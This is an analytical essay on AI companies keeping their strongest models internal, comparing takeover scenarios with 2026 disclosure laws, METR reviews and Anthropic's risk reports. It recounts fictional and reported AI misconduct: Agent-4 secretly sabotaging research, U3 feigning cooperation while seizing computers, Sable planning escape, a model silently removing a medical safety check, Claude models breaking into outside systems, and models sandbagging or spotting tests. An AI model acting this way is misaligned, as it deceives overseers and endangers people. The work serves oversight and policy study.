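Anthropic's shares jumped on the news that it had paused the release of its next model (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*), and investors didn't seem to mind a short delay. *Same Song, New Ticker* puts the rise at about 7%, but points out that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the price is poor evidence of what investors thought about the pause. They might react very differently if Anthropic announced that it would never sell its best model again.

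A company can also sell a model while using the same weights for research. Selling takes up chips and lets rivals learn from the model, but Fable 5 shows how a company can limit what rivals learn. Besides hacking and biology, its classifiers check for attempts to copy the model by training on its answers, and for requests to help build frontier AI, such as designing pretraining systems. Opus answers these requests instead.

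Anthropic said it did this because it didn't want to speed up developers whose safeguards might be worse than its own. Customers pay for most of what the model can do, but only Anthropic and a few partners can use the version that is best at building its successor. Mills describes a similar idea, in which companies would sell science or business products that run on their best models without giving customers direct access to the models. A company that did this could keep its revenue and release new products on schedule, and its customers couldn't easily tell how far ahead the internal model was.

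## How recent scenarios use undisclosed internal deployment

Stories about AI takeover are now often set in a company that sells one model while its staff use a better one. The best known is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, April 2025), which follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain. *AI 2027* is intended as a forecast, based on trends in compute and test scores, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The team chose 2027 because they thought it was the most likely single year for such powerful AI, although their median estimates were somewhat later.

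OpenBrain is a large, well-known company, not a hidden laboratory. It has the biggest data centres in the world and takes in $35 billion in 2026, and 60% of Americans say they disapprove of it. But the public doesn't know what its newest models can do, or how much of the company's research they are doing.

### From Agent-1 to the leak

OpenBrain finishes training Agent-1 in late 2025 and first uses it in-house, where it speeds up research on algorithms by 50%. By early 2026 several competitors' models match OpenBrain's older public model, and one of them is open-weight. OpenBrain responds by releasing Agent-1. Late in 2026 it adds a version that costs a tenth as much.

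In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's Agent-2 arrives in January 2027 and triples the speed of the company's AI research. The safety team finds that if Agent-2 escaped, it might be able to hack into other computers, copy itself onto them and avoid detection. OpenBrain says it is withholding the model because of such dangers, but it also wants to keep Agent-2 for its own research. In its notes, *AI 2027* calls it ironic that safety researchers had warned for years about companies using AI to speed up AI research in private, and that OpenBrain now cites that danger as a reason not to inform the public.

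Anthropic announced what Claude Mythos Preview could do when it withheld the model, but the fictional company OpenBrain discloses its model's abilities only to a silo of 250 people. The silo consists of 200 of OpenBrain's roughly 3,000 employees and 50 officials from the White House and four other parts of the government. Of the 200 employees, 140 work on making the models more capable and ten work on alignment, which means getting an AI to pursue the goals its developers intend.

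Chinese spies also know about Agent-2, and in February they steal its weights. The active part of the theft takes less than two hours. The Chinese government now has OpenBrain's best model, while American customers are still using Agent-1.

In March OpenBrain builds Agent-3 and runs 200,000 copies of it, which together do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers, each sped up 30 times. Agent-3 does much of its thinking in long lists of numbers instead of words, so OpenBrain's researchers can no longer simply read its reasoning. The company plans to keep the model in-house for the foreseeable future, so it puts less effort into stopping customers from misusing it.

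The British government's AI institute hears nothing about this. OpenBrain had promised to share its models with the institute before deployment, but it had defined "deployment" as release outside the company, so it can use Agent-2 and Agent-3 internally for months without breaking its promise. An agreement that takes effect only at release does not cover the period of internal use that Stix and colleagues warned about in the same month.

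In July the other American companies release models almost as good as the one OpenBrain had in January. OpenBrain then announces that it has achieved AGI. It keeps the full Agent-3 in-house and releases Agent-3-mini, a smaller model trained to imitate it. Agent-3-mini costs a tenth as much to run and is still better than a typical OpenBrain employee. Outside evaluators get Agent-3-mini only a week before the release and find that a modified copy could help amateurs design a biological weapon.

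The four-month gap between Agent-3 and its public version is ordinary for real companies. But OpenBrain's research on algorithms runs at about four times its old speed in the spring and ten times in June. If it ran at four times from March to May, the company did 22 months of research at the old speed in those four months. Better algorithms account for only about half of normal AI progress in the scenario, so by its rough rule this amounts to about 11 months of progress overall.

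By September OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any person, and the company makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Agent-4 has also developed goals of its own. It secretly sabotages some of the research that might expose them and plans to make its successor loyal to itself. Some researchers find signs of this and write a memo, which a whistleblower leaks to the New York Times in October. The public then hears of Agent-4 for the first time. Congress issues subpoenas, and allied governments are furious to learn that OpenBrain's best models were far ahead of those they had seen.

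This timing is plausible. If each of the 250 people in the silo had a 1% chance per year of leaking, the simple model used earlier for AI companies gives an 85% chance of a leak between January and October. It gives 26% at the lower rate suggested by the break-in at OpenAI's staff forum.

The leak is also the only disclosure in the story that competition doesn't force. OpenBrain releases Agent-1 after competitors catch up with its older model, and Agent-3-mini after they get close to Agent-2. It keeps its best model to itself when it has a comfortable lead. AI 2027 puts most competitors three to nine months behind OpenBrain, and with a smaller lead the company might have had to release Agent-2 as well.

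### When the competitors are close behind

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives OpenBrain a smaller lead, with two American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, only a month behind. In the spring of 2027, executives at the companies argue about whether to release their new models. Some want more time to fix faults, and say that serving customers would use up computers their own researchers need. Those who favour release win the argument, saying that the first company to sell will attract the most revenue and investment, which the companies need to keep building data centres.

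The new models can do a large share of software engineering and other remote work. Profits and unemployment both soar. Then a hospital network asks NeuroMorph's model to update the software behind its medicine dispensers. The model removes a rarely used safety check to make the software faster, and four intensive-care patients die. NeuroMorph discovers that the model knew about the risk of overdoses and told nobody.

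The scenario's author still thinks that public release probably makes it less likely that AI escapes control or that a few people seize power, because people who have seen what AI can do will demand more scrutiny. In the story, anger about lost jobs and the hospital deaths makes the government react more forcefully when the memo about Agent-4 leaks. The author chose these consequences, so they illustrate the argument but aren't evidence for it.

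Even here, OpenBrain again keeps its most dangerous model, Agent-4, in-house despite competition. Its customers have a recent model, but they don't have access to Agent-4, which is plotting against them. Agent-4 also lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of the model without OpenBrain noticing.

### When the company doesn't know either

Two other stories from 2025 focus more on what an AI hides from its own developer. *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (Clymer, 2025) describes a company that trains a powerful model called U3, which soon automates research inside the company. Some people worry about U3's goals and cannot read its thoughts, but their worries have little effect because competition with other companies and countries is so intense. U3 pretends to cooperate while it secretly takes control of the company's computers.

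The other story is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In 2011 Yudkowsky had imagined a small team building an AI in a basement, but in this 2025 book an AI company called Galvanic builds the dangerous AI. According to SuperSummary's summary of the book, Galvanic has just finished training a reasoning model called Sable, which remembers what it learns and performs better the more machines it runs on at once. Galvanic sets Sable to work on hard mathematical problems, and Sable begins to plan its escape while the company thinks the model is working on them.

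Galvanic is not especially reckless. On the book's website, *Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?* explains that the authors expect the worst real companies to be much less careful, and that one such company is enough to cause a disaster. Another page, *Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?*, says a sufficiently cautious company would shut Sable down at the first warning signs. If new approaches produced more warnings, it would give up until researchers understood alignment much better, even if that took many years.

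The video channel AI in Context later retold the story without some of Sable's unusual features. *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies and the AI in Context retelling* says that more capable versions of existing technology might be dangerous enough without those features. The retelling therefore doesn't require a company to hide a breakthrough, only a better model of a familiar kind.

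The table compares these stories with the Omega story on the five things a developer can hide. The entries describe what the public knows before the crisis.

| Question | *Life 3.0* | *AI 2027* | Competing AIs | Clymer's story | Sable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the project exist? | Hidden | Known | Known | Known | Known |
| Does the newest system exist? | Hidden | Agent-4 is hidden until the leak | Agent-4 is hidden until the leak | U3 works in-house | Sable works in-house |
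| How capable is it? | Hidden | Known to the silo and spies | Partly visible from models on sale | Known mainly to staff | Not fully known even to staff |
| How did the developer make it? | Hidden | Hidden, but spies steal the weights | Hidden, but spies steal the weights | Not a theme | Not a theme |
| What is it for? | Hidden | Automated AI research, hidden from the public | Automated AI research, alongside public products | Automated AI research, while U3 hides its own aims | Mathematics, while Sable hides its own aims |

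Keeping an internal deployment undisclosed takes much less effort than hiding a whole project. The Omegas need thousands of false names, invented film suppliers and scientists who never compare notes. OpenBrain already has an explanation for its computers, staff and electricity bill, so it mostly needs to withhold an announcement.

A disclosure rule could have revealed Agent-2, because OpenBrain knew what the model could do. It would have revealed less about U3 or Sable, because their developers didn't know the models' aims, much as nobody in *Avogadro Corp* knew what the email program had become. Outsiders could have helped in those cases only if they had been able to test the models themselves.

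### Kokotajlo's case against training AGI in secret

*AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, argues in an essay for the AI Futures Project that training AGI in secret would be unsafe and unethical. Only a few dozen people would be responsible for judging whether the AI was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously.

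Kokotajlo recalls that some physicists on the Manhattan Project feared the first atomic test would set fire to the atmosphere. They did calculations, argued for a while and concluded that the test was safe. He expects equally serious arguments inside an AGI project, but with fewer calculations and more speculation, because nobody has laws that predict what goals an AI will learn from its training.

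Most faults in an AI would do limited harm, because people would notice and correct them. But if a fault led the AI to conceal it, the company would keep giving the AI more access and responsibility, so a single such fault could be catastrophic. Kokotajlo thinks a hurried project would probably produce at least a few faults of this kind, and that a small group under pressure would be inclined to believe that all was well.

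His ethical argument applies even if the AI works perfectly. The few people in charge could tell it to help them take over the American government, and later the world. They might also abuse it in smaller ways, such as by asking it how to avoid a trial for any reckless decisions they had made on the way to AGI.

Telling the president wouldn't solve this. Kokotajlo thinks even a company with bad intentions would tell the White House, to protect itself. A president who first heard about the project from a whistleblower might shut it down, but one who already knew would probably see the whistleblower as a traitor.

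Kokotajlo used to think that openness was more dangerous than secrecy. He expected it to cause a race, which somebody would win by neglecting safety or by using AGI to seize power, and he thought the best protection was for good people to build AGI first. He now believes that companies are already racing about as hard as they can, so an announcement would make little difference, and that even good people would be tempted to abuse so much power. He also expects the Chinese government to find out even without an announcement.

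He proposes that once a company's AI reaches a certain level, the company should publish the test scores of its best internal models and its reasons for thinking them safe, and let its staff criticise those reasons in public. It should also give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to every model it still uses in-house. He thinks this would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into looking for faults. He doesn't want companies to publish the weights, which terrorists could use.

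The most practical objection is that openness helps other developers go faster, which was one of Anthropic's reasons for removing material from METR's report on its research. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, McCandlish added that revealing what was behind the speed-up would worsen the risks METR was worried about. Kokotajlo could reply that he is asking for scores and safety arguments, not methods, but these are hard to separate. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) contains METR's main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check most of the reasons behind them.

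His belief that companies are already racing as hard as they can may also be wrong. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Dario Amodei's call for a voluntary slowdown in autumn 2026. If companies can choose to slow down, they can probably also speed up, and news that a competitor had AGI would give them a strong reason to.

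Giving ten thousand researchers access would create more opportunities for theft. Unauthorised people got into Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced its limited release, which involved far fewer organisations. Kokotajlo accepts that bad actors would learn some things sooner, but says people exaggerate this harm because China probably knows already. His argument is good for a state with spies in every AI company, but weaker for criminals and smaller competitors, who have to rely on what companies publish.

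Kokotajlo also concedes that the same few people would still make the decisions, though more people would argue with them. He is more confident that secrecy would be harmful than that his proposals are the right remedy. He acknowledges that AGI might be impossible to hide, for instance if a company could train it only by letting it learn from millions of customers.

### What AI researchers expected

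Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), and asked whether companies would release models that could do AI research. Of the 20 who answered clearly, ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six gave more complicated answers, such as that it would depend on the company.

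The abstract gives a higher figure, with 17 of the 25 expecting companies or governments to increasingly keep advanced coding or research abilities for themselves. The broader wording may explain the difference, since a person could agree with it and still expect companies to sell a weaker version. "Internal" meant hidden from the public and customers, but not necessarily from the government, so OpenBrain's silo would count as internal.

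The most common reason for expecting secrecy, given in 12 interviews, was that a public model would help competitors. People in 10 interviews mentioned the shortage of compute. One former employee of a leading AI company estimated that $100,000 of computing might do AI research worth $1 million in salaries, so renting the computers to customers would waste them. Google DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis described the same conflict between research and customers in January 2026, when he told Semafor that the company had to "balance serving with training" (Albergotti, 2026, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*).

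Money was the main reason for expecting public release, and it also came up in ten interviews. A start-up founder said researchers think mostly about superintelligence, while their companies have to raise another $20 billion every year and show investors growing revenue. In seven interviews, people thought the government might step in to prevent secrecy, and one person imagined an FBI raid. In three interviews, people doubted that companies could keep such an advantage secret for long, because staff change jobs, spies steal secrets and other researchers have the same ideas.

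One researcher at a leading company thought AI companies would want to sell to the rest of the world because they know so little about fields other than AI. A PhD student expected a company to compromise by keeping its large model in-house and using it to train cheaper ones for customers, much as with Agent-3-mini. Anthropic's limits on what customers could do with Claude Fable 5 were a similar compromise.

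These figures can't be assumed to represent the profession. Only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part, and those with strong views on the subject may have been more willing. Field and colleagues found ten of the 25 through professional contacts or other participants, and the rest through relevant papers and workshops. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four had done so in the past. Nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

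Claude, an AI model, sorted the answers into categories. Even a random sample of 20 answers would have a margin of error of about 22 percentage points around the 50%. The interviews are better evidence of the reasons researchers find persuasive, and those reasons closely match the arguments in the fictional boardrooms. The participants also made their forecasts before any company had withheld a model as capable as Mythos.

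### Is research already speeding up out of sight?

All of these scenarios except the Sable story depend on AI greatly speeding up research inside a company before the public notices. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that this wasn't happening there to any significant degree. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but its internal measure of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The new model Gemini 4 Argon had scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more compute and investment.

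Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, discussed the faster pace of AI development in an interview with the Financial Times at the end of November. According to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026), he attributed it to advances in recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors. Mathur (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*, likewise says this was behind the recent leap in ability. But according to unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026), he gave it only part of the credit and did not say how much.

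The two accounts may both be true. Google released another model, Gemini 4 Neon, in November, after the October report, and AI can help researchers greatly without yet changing the long-term trend. Kavukcuoglu was also explaining why Google was catching up with its competitors, so he had reason to emphasise success. The October report is better evidence because it includes measurements. It also suggests that automating code need not speed up research much. Even in *AI 2027*, the equivalent of 50,000 superhumanly fast programmers makes research on algorithms only four times faster, because the company still needs computers for its experiments.

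Anthropic's research has clearly sped up. METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though the true figure could be as low as 1.3 times or as high as three. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and that it attributed around 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI. People still directed the work, and AI mostly assisted them.

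Some of the models responsible were not public. METR called three of them Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and The Indian Express reports that their training ended between July and October 2026. In informal polls, staff who used the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered these polls very weak evidence, because people answered quickly and one person's productivity isn't the same as the company's. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 four days after METR's report, and it could have been one of the three under another name.

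This is faster than the scenario's timetable. By the rough rule in *AI 2027*, OpenBrain doubles its overall speed in March 2027, five months after the date of METR's estimate for Anthropic. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also puts reality several months ahead of the scenario and says that full recursive self-improvement would follow within a year if the trend continued. But METR's figure applies to tasks that have clear instructions and are easy to score, so it may overstate progress on the vaguer parts of research. METR found no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but said it wasn't confident about this.

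Outsiders could have known about most of the speed-up, though they had to trust Anthropic's own estimate. The company had already published a figure of 1.7 times in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, and adding the unreleased models raised it to 1.9. thezvi argues, however, that someone looking only at public models could still have seen a single jump with Mythos and otherwise normal progress, and that the internal models rule this out.

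Outsiders may underestimate what a company can do even when they have the same model. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom thezvi quotes, guesses that AI companies use about 10,000 times more compute with their models than ordinary customers do. If a model gets better when it runs on more machines, as Sable does, a customer who tests one copy will learn little about what thousands of copies can do together.

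The public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report show a smaller but better documented difference. Brinsa (2026) compares them in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, it gave a central estimate of just under two and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the private indicators.

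METR said the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring," according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold for automated research. The fictional OpenBrain conceals an intelligence explosion, while Anthropic gave readers a somewhat low estimate and let METR correct it about three months later. At the pace METR measured, the company would have made about six months of progress in that time.

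## What companies must tell outsiders about internal models

By the time a company releases a model, its staff may have been using it for months. METR's January 2025 article *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argues that tests done just before a public release therefore come too late for some of the worst dangers. Such tests suit cars and toys, which mostly endanger the people who buy them, but a powerful AI can endanger people who never use it while it is still inside the company.

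Someone could steal an internal model's weights at any time after training, even if nobody at the company was using the model. An employee could misuse it, or a few executives could decide in private what to do with it. The model could also pursue aims nobody had given it, perhaps by sabotaging research or copying itself to outside computers, and this could start during training. METR still wanted companies to test models before release, but it also wanted them to look for dangerous abilities before most of their staff got access, secure the weights before developing anything stronger, and publish their rules for deciding whether a model is safe enough to use.

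Two sets of incidents in 2026 support this argument. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had escaped from a testing environment. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' computer systems during hacking tests. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet.

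Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed them on 30 July. It found the fourth, a break-in from January, in August while preparing transcripts to share with METR, an outside evaluator. A duty to report known incidents would not have revealed the break-in sooner, because Anthropic was unaware of it for about seven months. The company then searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

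### What the laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first American state law to deal with this problem directly. It defines catastrophic risk to include risk from developing, storing or using a model, as well as from releasing it. The largest developers must publish a safety framework that covers internal use. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set.

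The public doesn't see these summaries, which are exempt from California's public records law. The public gets a report on a model only when the developer makes the model available to somebody outside the company. The emergency office must publish a yearly report starting in 2027, but this will cover serious incidents, with the companies' names removed.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and amended in early 2026, is similar but takes effect only on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce those rules a year later. A voluntary code of practice explains how companies can comply.

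| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and yearly revenue above $500 million | Much the same developers | Developers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The Commission's AI Office |
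| Regular reports on internal use | Usually every three months | Every three months | None, but a model report is due when a model goes on the market |
| Serious incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Within 72 hours | Within 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| What the public sees | The safety framework, and a report at release | Much the same | Summaries of the framework and model report, where needed to reduce risk |
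| Whistleblower protection | For staff who work on serious risks | None in the act | The EU's general whistleblower rules, since August 2026 |

The revenue threshold matters especially for secret projects, because a company with no customers has no revenue. A well-funded laboratory like Safe Superintelligence could therefore train an enormous model without having to send California quarterly summaries. The Omegas would also have been exempt at first, since $1 million a day is only about $365 million a year.

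The compute threshold also looks dated. Most of the Claude models of 2026 fell below it, so on a plain reading of SB 53 they are not "frontier models" and the duties for such models don't apply to them. A company can still choose to report on them. Starting in 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to change the definitions.

California's definition of a serious incident is also narrow. A theft of model weights or a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count without any injury if the deception shows a much greater risk of catastrophe. The Claude break-ins probably fell outside this definition, but Anthropic disclosed them anyway.

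SB 53 protects employees who tell the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company about a serious danger, but only if the employees' work involves assessing or managing such risks. This part of the law doesn't cover reports to journalists or outside evaluators, so it would have been little help to the three OpenAI researchers in a dispute over contact with METR. The European rules cover more kinds of workers, but most employees of the leading companies work in the United States.

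### Three gaps

Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, compared these laws with a bill introduced in the US Senate in September 2025. They found that all four rest on an assumption from ordinary product law that a company develops a product before selling it, and that the danger begins with the sale.

California and New York expect developers to review the risks before using a model "extensively" in-house, but neither law defines the word, so it is unclear which uses are covered. A company that gave a new model to 200 researchers could argue that this was a limited trial, even if those researchers were the people building its successor. The Senate bill would have gone further than either state by letting officials demand code and weights, but its penalties applied only to systems released outside the company.

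The laws also rely on checks at particular moments, while an internal model can change every day. Customers want a product that behaves consistently from week to week, which encourages companies to release distinct versions. Developers can keep training an internal model, connect it to other systems and let it start new training runs without calling the result a new version. None of the laws states exactly which changes require a fresh assessment, and under the European code the developer decides whether a change is big enough to matter.

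Quarterly reports can come too late to disclose a model before the company announces it. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview 42 days after staff started using it. If a company starts using a model on a random day, the chance that a quarterly report falls due in the next 42 days is about 46%.

The last gap Kwon and Casper describe is that regulators don't know which internal models exist. Complaints from users, tests by academics and comparisons by competitors provide information only about public models, so officials would have to know about an internal model before they could ask the right questions. New York will at least have a register of the companies, though not of their models. Neither state's law provides for an independent check of the summaries. By contrast, the American nuclear regulator keeps inspectors at power stations, and drug companies have to submit trial plans before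 they test a medicine on people.

A registration rule would not reveal a truly hidden project, because its owners could fail to register it. But a known company, which can now legally say nothing about its internal models, would have to lie to the state to keep one secret, and more of its employees might refuse to take part.

### Does European law already apply?

Whether a company must report to the EU on a model it never releases depends on the answer to this question. Pistillo (2026) sets out the arguments on both sides in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* and calls the question open.

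The best argument that the act covers internal models is that it applies to anyone who puts an AI system "into service", which it defines to include supplying a system for one's own use in the EU. It also applies to organisations based in the EU that use AI systems, and to some outside the EU if people in the EU use their systems' output. A company in California could therefore come under the act by giving its Paris office an internal model. If only staff in San Francisco used the model, the company would have a much better argument that the act didn't apply.

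However, a company could claim two exemptions for a model that does only AI research. The first covers systems and models developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. The second covers research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service.

The research exemption is hard to use for a model that also repairs the company's products or reviews its contracts, because the model then has more than one purpose. Kwon and Casper read the exemption as narrow. The testing exemption ends once a system is in service, so it doesn't determine whether internal use counts as service. Pistillo argues that the provisions are compatible if each one covers a different stage or purpose.

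One paragraph of the act's introductory notes, which courts use to interpret it, supports both sides. It states that the obligations for models should not apply to "purely internal processes" that aren't essential to a product and don't affect people's rights, but it adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. The models in *AI 2027* would surely be among them.

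If internal use counts, the developer has to send the AI Office a report on the model's risks by the time staff start using it in earnest. Otherwise, the report can wait until the release, and may never be due for a model that never goes on sale. The company would still have to report serious incidents, and its general safety framework would describe how it handles risk. In *AI 2027*, the fictional British institute no longer sees OpenBrain's models because of the same kind of definition.

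### What companies publish anyway

Most of what outsiders know about internal models comes from documents that companies published voluntarily or made much longer than any law required. *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that information on automated AI research came almost entirely from "patchy, voluntary releases". New transparency laws had not changed this, because they didn't focus on measures of such research.

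System cards are the most familiar of these documents, but they usually come out with the model and describe the version on sale. For example, Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, did not show customers how good the company's best research model was. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the model was a variant of the one METR had called Model 3, and METR had tested an earlier version that was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released. Anthropic also already had Model 4.

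Company risk reports can cover unreleased models because they describe the company's overall position at a given date. In October 2025, Anthropic published a trial version, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). The report put the risk of Anthropic's models acting against people's interests with catastrophic results at "very low, but not fully negligible". In early 2026, the company adopted a policy of publishing such reports every three to six months. As thezvi points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, it can change this policy whenever it likes.

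Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is the fullest account any company has given of its internal models. It came out on 14 August and describes the situation on 15 July. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models (those with aims their developers didn't intend) from "very low" to "low". The company also revealed Model 2, an internal model that was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5 and that it had no plans to release.

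The report contained several embarrassing admissions. For eleven months, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons had not run on its contractors' conversations with its models. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* also lists a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources had run without monitoring or restrictions. No competitor or customer could have discovered these lapses alone, so the admissions make it more believable that Anthropic was trying to be candid. They don't show that the company had found every problem, as the January break-in demonstrates.

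Test results may also be misleading. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic warned models may recognise a test more often than researchers think and behave differently because of it. A model might even do badly on purpose. Publishing more scores wouldn't solve this, but publishing how staff use the model and what goes wrong would give outsiders other evidence to judge by.

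Ratings that compare AI companies provide little information about internal models. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, gave developers an average of 40 points out of 100 in its December 2025 edition, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The index focuses on each company's flagship product, so a company could score high while having a much better model in-house. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, also from December 2025, gave Anthropic and OpenAI its highest overall grade, a C+.

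### What outsiders would need to know

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes questions that companies could answer in system cards or confidential reports to regulators. The questions cover any model that does important work inside the company, even if the public can also use it. Otherwise a company could put a restricted version of its main research model on sale, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5, and leave the model out of its disclosures.

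Their questions fall into four categories.

- **Capabilities.** How is the internal model related to the public ones, and how much better is it at things like hacking? How does it score on tests of AI research? What share of the computing used to run models in-house goes to it?
- **Usage.** What work does it do, and does it run for minutes or days without a person steering it? How many of the changes to the training of new models does a human expert review?
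- **Safety mitigations.** How does the company monitor the model, and has it tried to get the model to fool the monitors?
- **Governance.** Who has access, which uses does the company forbid, and what will it do if the model behaves alarmingly?

The usage questions seem the most valuable for detecting the situation in *AI 2027*. Outsiders can learn from a test score that a model could automate research, but they need to know how many days it works unsupervised to tell whether the company is letting it. Companies also have the most reason to hide these answers, because they could show competitors where in the training process AI is most useful, and a company that admitted to reviewing hardly anything would invite criticism.

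Disclosure can do harm in other ways. Details of a monitoring system could help a hacker, or a misaligned model that later read about it, avoid the system. News that a company had moved most of its computers to internal research might lead its competitors to do the same. METR acknowledged in 2025 that keeping a model's existence secret gives it some protection from theft. It compared responsible disclosure to how researchers handle software flaws, which they report first to the people who can fix them.

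Charnock and colleagues would address most of these drawbacks by varying how much detail companies give to different groups. The public would get broad summaries, sometimes after a delay, while regulators and evaluators bound by confidentiality agreements would get the details. Companies would report test scores after each major update or every 90 days, whichever came sooner.

Briefing outsiders adds people who know the secret, but usually not many. If 3,000 employees already know about a model, briefing 30 officials and evaluators who are each as likely to leak as an employee raises the expected number of leaks by 1%. If only 50 employees know, the increase is 60%. So the security objection is weakest for a model that the whole company uses, and strongest for one known only to a small secret group, which outsiders have most reason to worry about.

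Companies especially fear that evaluators will later work for a competitor. METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher into OpenAI for their trial in the summer of 2026, and both researchers had to use computers that stayed on the premises. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages of findings, while the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently reveal what it had removed.

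### What METR saw in Anthropic's report

METR had reached different conclusions in earlier reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. In *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR's staff agreed that the risk was very low, after seeing redacted and unredacted drafts and other internal material. But METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

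*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) shows what a confidential document can add to an outside review. The three METR researchers worked only from the internal version of the August report, without access to Anthropic's systems, and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have removed any part of the review or stopped its publication, but it made no redactions. METR changed some wording after hearing from the company but didn't change any conclusions.

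Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, and that the faults it knows about would do little harm. It thinks a model is very unlikely to have a severe, unnoticed fault that is present in nearly everything it does. If a model did have one, Anthropic thinks it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe, so its argument relies heavily on no such fault existing.

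Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mostly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." They also weren't confident that the company's methods would detect it if the risk rose.

The public version left out examples about how well Anthropic monitored its models. After reading them, METR's researchers thought the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader of the public report could therefore reach the same verdict of "low" for a worse reason, by trusting the safeguards more than METR did. The difference will matter more with each new model, because limited ability stops being a protection as models improve.

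METR got far more access for its November study of how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up. This time it had the right to say whether the company had removed anything and whether METR's findings depended on the missing parts. But the greater access led to a report that readers were less able to check. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German reprint on uncutnews.ch, includes METR's admission that the public had to rely on METR's judgement far more than was ideal.

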